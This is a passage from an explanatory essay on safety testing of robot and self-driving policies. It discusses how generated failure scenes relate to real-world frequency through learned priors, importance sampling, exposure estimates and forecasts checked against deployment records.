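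In Koren and colleagues' crosswalk example, a car approaches a pedestrian, and the search controls the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. The search penalises unusual behaviour by its distance from an assumed average, not by a measured probability. For a similar search in a kitchen, someone would have to state how often people nudge cups.

Lee and colleagues also describe a version that looks for the most likely path on which a new system fails and an older one doesn't. The older system's success also suggests that the task could be done.

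### Learned models of traffic and of rooms

Developers can also train a model, called a learned prior, on many ordinary scenes and use it to estimate how probable a new one is. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, built one for traffic and used it in a system called STRIVE.

They trained a neural network on eight-second clips of recorded traffic. The network represents each vehicle's next six seconds of movement as a short list of numbers, z, and gives a probability for z based on the vehicle's past and the map. STRIVE starts from a recorded scene and adjusts the z of the other vehicles until one of them hits the planner, the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path. The search minimises a sum of four terms:

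L_adv + L_prior + L_init + L_coll

The first term shrinks as another vehicle gets closer to the planner's car. The third keeps the scene close to the recording, and the fourth discourages the other vehicles from hitting each other or leaving the road. The second contains the learned prior:

L_prior = −(1/N) Σ γᵢ log p(zᵢ)

Here N is the number of vehicles, and the weight γᵢ is close to 1 for a bystander and close to 0 for the vehicle about to cause the crash. Rempe and colleagues introduced this weight because the recordings contained no collisions, and with a strong prior they found it difficult to make any vehicle collide with the planner. The bystanders therefore drive as people do in the recordings, while the prior barely constrains the vehicle causing the crash. That vehicle still moves as a real one can, but the prior gives no estimate of how often a driver would behave like this.

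STRIVE then checks whether the crash was avoidable. It keeps the other vehicles on their paths and searches for a path that lets the planner's car avoid the crash. If it finds none, it discards the scene. With a simple rule-based planner, STRIVE caused collisions in 27.4% of the scenes it worked on, compared with 1.2% before the changes, and it found an escape path for 86.8% of the crashes. The check supports the possibility premise in the same way that a person steering a robot arm through a scene does. The 27.4% is the search's success rate, not a crash rate for any road.

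Ignoring how often hard scenes occur can make a system worse. When Rempe and colleagues retuned the planner on ordinary and generated scenes together, its collision rate fell from 68.6% to 51.4% on new hard scenes but rose from 4.6% to 6.0% on ordinary ones. At these rates, retuning would reduce collisions overall only if hard scenes made up more than about 7.5% of the planner's driving, and near-collisions are much rarer than that in real traffic. Rempe and colleagues avoided the increase on ordinary scenes by giving the planner a second group of settings, which it uses only when a learned component detects danger. The collision rate was then 4.6% on ordinary scenes and 54.3% on hard ones.

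For robots, *Steerable Scene Generation with Post Training and Inference-Time Search* (Pfaff, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trained a prior on more than 44 million arrangements of small objects on tables, on shelves and in restaurants. The prior learned these arrangements well. On living-room shelves, a classifier trained to tell generated scenes from training scenes was right 52.8% of the time, which is close to guessing.

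Pfaff and colleagues' prior was trained on scenes from a program that places objects by rules. If the rules put a spoon in the mug in one scene out of ten, the prior learns that frequency, regardless of how often it occurs in real places. Pfaff and colleagues acknowledge that such data may not capture the complexity of real places. The prior could learn from real scenes, but they describe large collections of these in the required form as scarce.

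They also show how to steer the prior away from its training data, in which shelves held at most 23 objects. When they rewarded it for adding objects, it learned to produce considerably fuller shelves. When they pushed it close to the maximum number of objects the model can represent, the scenes no longer resembled the training data. A developer could instead steer the prior towards scenes in which a policy fails. The more it is steered, the less one can infer from its output about how common a scene is, even under the original rules.

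### Why the most probable scene may be unrealistic

Even with perfect probabilities, choosing the most probable scene would be a poor way to get a realistic one. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) explains why using a simulated coin that lands heads slightly more often than tails. If it lands heads 51% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about seven times as probable as any particular sequence with 51 heads and 49 tails. But anyone who saw 100 heads would suspect a fault in the program, because there are about 10²⁹ sequences with 51 heads and only one with 100.

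Suppose a kitchen contains 20 objects, and each is in its usual place 60% of the time, independently of the others. The most probable arrangement has all 20 in place, but only about one kitchen in 27,000 looks like that. On average, eight objects are out of place. A search for the most likely failure would tend to produce an otherwise perfectly tidy kitchen with one thing wrong, so it could miss failures that occur only in ordinary clutter.

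Theis shows that choosing scenes of about average probability, instead of the highest possible, does not solve the problem either. With a fair coin, every sequence of a given length has the same probability, so 100 heads passes the test like any other sequence of 100 flips.

Quantities such as mass or brightness add another problem, since their probability density depends on the scale. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a system that searches for failures in pick-and-place tasks, describes each scene by eight properties, including the object's mass, which ranges from 50 grams to 2 kilograms on a logarithmic scale. If one tester draws masses evenly on that scale, half of the objects weigh less than 316 grams. If another draws them evenly in kilograms, only about 14% do. Both testers cover the whole range, but a gripper that drops heavy objects would fail much less often in the first tester's scenes.

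Theis proposes a measure that would avoid the problems with coins, which he calls a universal critic:

U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x)

In the formula U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x), P(x) is the probability of x under the process that should have produced it, and K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x. A high U means that x is unrealistic. For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, −log₂ P(x) is always 1,000. A program of perhaps 100 bits can print 1,000 heads, so U is about 900. A sequence without any pattern needs a program of about 1,000 bits, so U is near 0.

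No method can compute K exactly for every x, so Theis offers the critic as a guide for designing practical measures. The critic also requires P. Theis considers data realistic if it is a plausible sample from a particular distribution, so a table with 30 steaming baskets may be realistic for a dim sum restaurant but not for a flat with one tenant.

### From hard scenes back to an ordinary failure rate

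If the tester knows how often each kind of scene occurs, hard scenes can also help measure the failure rate in ordinary use. In driving, *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines the crash rate as the average outcome over scenarios drawn from the natural distribution p. Measuring this rate by drawing scenarios directly from p takes a long time because crashes are rare. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) estimates that demonstrating a vehicle's safety this way would take hundreds of millions of miles.

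Importance sampling shortens the test. The tester draws scenes from another distribution, q, in which hard scenes are common, and gives each result a weight that corrects for this:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ fail(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here fail(xᵢ) is 1 if the policy fails in scene xᵢ and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of trials. Suppose raised tables occur in 2% of tasks, as in the earlier example, and the policy also fails 10% of the time at ordinary tables. The tester runs 100 trials, half of them at raised tables.

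| | Raised tables | Ordinary tables |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real tasks (p) | 2% | 98% |
| Share of test trials (q) | 50% | 50% |
| Weight (p/q) | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| Failures in 50 trials | 45 | 5 |
| Weighted failures | 1.8 | 9.8 |

The policy failed in half of the 100 trials, but the weighted failures add up to 11.6, so the estimated failure rate in real use is 11.6%. If robots met raised tables in 20% of tasks instead, the same trials would give an estimate of 26%. The trials can't show which estimate is right, because the two differ only in p.

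The method also requires q to include every kind of scene in which the policy might fail in real use. A tester who tried only raised tables would miss the failures at ordinary tables, which account for most of the total here.

Uneven weights make the estimate less precise. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of trial i. For the table above it is about 52, so the 100 trials are worth about as much as 52 equally weighted ones.

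He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, used importance weights to estimate how often a real robot arm running the VLA π0.5 would fail to pick up a banana and put it down. The estimated failure rate was 11.15% for the original policy and 3.72% after training on scenes that a learned model rated as risky, with the original policy kept for the easier scenes. Each estimate comes from 50 trials with an effective sample size of 12.44. He and colleagues call the estimates imprecise, and a policy that fails 11% of the time would get through 12 ordinary trials without a failure about a quarter of the time. The weights also refer to a pool of scenarios that the researchers defined, so the estimates are failure rates for that pool and not for people's kitchens.

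Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at selected moments and drive normally otherwise. The tested car crashed in 0.32% of runs in this traffic, 20,000 times the rate of about 0.000016% in simulated natural traffic. After weighting, the two kinds of test gave matching crash rates. Reaching the same precision took about 190 million runs in natural traffic and about 91,000 in the dangerous traffic.

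They also drove a real car on two test tracks in Michigan among virtual vehicles. Their estimates reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. They calculate that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million runs.

### Records of ordinary scenes

Feng and colleagues could compute these weights because their natural traffic came from large recordings of real driving. Sensors at intersections are another source of such data. CCAT, a research centre that helped fund the study, describes such sensors in Ann Arbor and Detroit in its notice *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023). They record the type, speed and direction of each road user.

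*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) notes that, with such data, an estimated crash rate under natural conditions can be compared with that of human drivers, who have 1.26 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. The frequencies are still incomplete, because Feng and colleagues mainly modelled vehicle movements and road shape and would need more recordings to add weather. They also checked their estimates against simulated natural traffic, so the agreement doesn't show that either the estimates or the simulated traffic match later crashes on real roads.

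The robot studies in this section are not based on such records. He and colleagues defined their own pool of scenarios, Pfaff and colleagues trained their model on scenes that a program had arranged, and *ROBOGATE* gives each property a range without stating how often robots encounter each value. A household robot's developer would need a large sample of ordinary homes that shows what stands where at different times of day, preferably recorded before anyone tidies up.

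Data on how often different scenes occur is harder to collect for homes than for roads. A sensor at a public intersection can record thousands of cars before the first self-driving one arrives, but kitchens are private, and people may change how they leave things once a robot works there. Warehouses are probably easier than homes, because one company controls the building and can count what its cameras record. For a humanoid robot meant for homes, shops and factories, developers need scene frequencies for each kind of place and an estimate of how much time the robot will spend in each.

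Estimating what share of scenes end in an accident requires records of the scenes in which nothing went wrong, as well as records of accidents. Thirty reports of robots knocking knives off tables could come from 300 encounters with knives or from 30 million.

An engineer can estimate how often a common scene occurs from fairly few recorded tasks. If a robot meets a raised table about once in 50 tasks, 1,000 recorded tasks would include about 20 raised tables, which is enough to put the true share between roughly 1% and 3%. Rare scenes need far more data. If a knife across a cup never appears in three million tasks, the engineer can be about 95% confident that it happens less than once in a million tasks.

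### Objections to asking about exposure

An odd scene can still expose a cause of failure that also operates in ordinary ones, like the habit of reaching for the cup's usual spot. Rempe and colleagues found that many of the crashes in STRIVE's scenes were head-on or from behind, and that their planner couldn't avoid them because it couldn't change lanes. Those exact crashes may never happen, but a car that can't change lanes will get into trouble on many roads. Retraining results also support this, since policies improved more widely after training on hard scenes from RoboART, Geometric Red-Teaming and Q-DEG.

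The engineer can then group failures by cause, as Rempe and colleagues grouped theirs by type of collision, and estimate how often each cause, instead of each scene, occurs in ordinary use. If a robot drops the cup because of the knife's reflection, the engineer needs to estimate how often shiny objects are near the cup, which may be once in ten tasks instead of once in a million.

A second objection is that people sometimes arrange scenes on purpose. A bored teenager may discover that the robot throws any cup with a spoon in it, and a burglar may look for a doormat pattern that makes it open the door. How often these scenes occur naturally then doesn't matter, because somebody will set them up as often as they like. A search for failures is a reasonable way to imitate what such a person would do.

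Exposure still matters when people set up scenes on purpose, but it depends on what they can arrange and what they gain from it. Anyone can put a spoon in a cup, but few people can change the friction of a table or the angle of the sun. Once a video showing how to make the robot fail has spread, a scene that used to occur once in a million tasks may occur every day. An engineer should give more weight to a failure that is easy to set up, especially if causing it is funny or profitable.

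The third objection is that some harms are so bad that even rare scenes deserve testing. *ROBOGATE*, for instance, allows no collisions but treats a timeout as poor performance. The objection is right, and the exposure premise already takes harm into account. A large fleet also meets rare scenes more often. If 10,000 robots each do 20 tasks a day, they do 73 million tasks a year and meet the one-in-a-million knife about 73 times. With a failure rate of 80%, they would fail about 58 times, and ignoring those failures would be hard to defend if several led to serious injuries.

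But the engineer still needs a rough frequency. Without one, any imaginable catastrophe will outrank every ordinary fault, and a search can produce such catastrophes faster than anyone can fix them. An estimate within a factor of ten is often enough. If the knife turns up ten times as often as assumed, its failures must still be 2,250 times as harmful as those at the table to matter as much, so the engineer's decision may well be the same.

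### Reasonably foreseeable scenes

Before deployment, even a rough estimate of how often a scene will occur may be a guess. Safety standards offer a rule that doesn't require this estimate. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise although no part of the vehicle is broken, for example because a sensor works poorly in low sun. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as when a driver stops watching the road because the assistance system seems to manage. The manufacturer has to consider such drivers without first estimating how many there will be.

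A robot's test scene could count as plausible if someone who knows the place could expect it to occur while the robot works there. A raised table or a knife lying across a cup easily meets this standard, while a flashing purple lamp is plausible in a nightclub but not in a home. Among the failures in plausible scenes, the developer could fix or guard against every one that might seriously hurt someone, and rank the rest by roughly how often the scenes occur.

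The rule requires people to foresee the scene, which is easier than foreseeing what the policy will do in it. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) describes the failures of capable robot policies as "difficult to predict a priori". A generator can find the failure, so a person only has to recognise the scene, which is easier than inventing one. Many people would remember leaving a knife across a cup, but few would think to list it as a test condition.

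How likely a failing scene is in deployment depends on how broadly the tester describes it. A developer who wants to dismiss a failure can always make it look rare with a narrow description, such as "a bread knife at 37 degrees across a blue cup", so the description should cover every scene in which the policy fails for the same reason. Estimates also depend on what people have seen. Somebody who has never lived with small children may reject scenes that a parent sees every week, just as a realism judge may reject whatever looks odd. Asking several people from different households would reduce this problem.

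### Predictions that later records can check

The clearest way to find out whether generated failures matter would be to predict them before deployment and compare the predictions with what happens. The developer would publish a list of scene types, each with a fixed definition, an expected frequency and an expected failure rate. The robots would then record how often they meet each type and how often they fail in it.

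Suppose the developer predicts that in 10,000 tasks, robots will meet a raised table 200 times and fail 180 times. According to the records, they actually meet one 60 times and fail 51 times. The failure rate of 85% is close to the predicted 90%, but the scene was less than a third as common as predicted. A developer who counted only failures would see 51 instead of 180 and might wrongly conclude that the simulator had overestimated how often robots fail when they meet a raised table.

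The records would also show which failures the generator missed. If the robots failed 400 times and only 51 of those failures were of a listed type, the list covered about 13% of them. Testing the listed scenes more thoroughly could not produce this figure, because it depends on failures missing from the list.

The developer has to fix the definitions in advance, or it could later stretch "raised table" to include any failure near a table. If the developer repairs a predicted failure before release, the predicted failure rate can no longer be checked, but the developer can still check how often the scene occurs, since the repair doesn't change how high people's tables are. The robot itself could do much of the counting, so that only totals leave the home.

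Neither Feng and colleagues' comparison with simulated traffic nor He and colleagues' weighted trials check a forecast against a later record of real use. For a robot fleet, this check could start with a few common scenes. If 100 robots each did 20 tasks a day, they would finish 10,000 tasks in five days, enough to test a prediction about raised tables. They would need more than four years to complete the three million tasks needed to test a prediction about knives, so that test would require a larger fleet.
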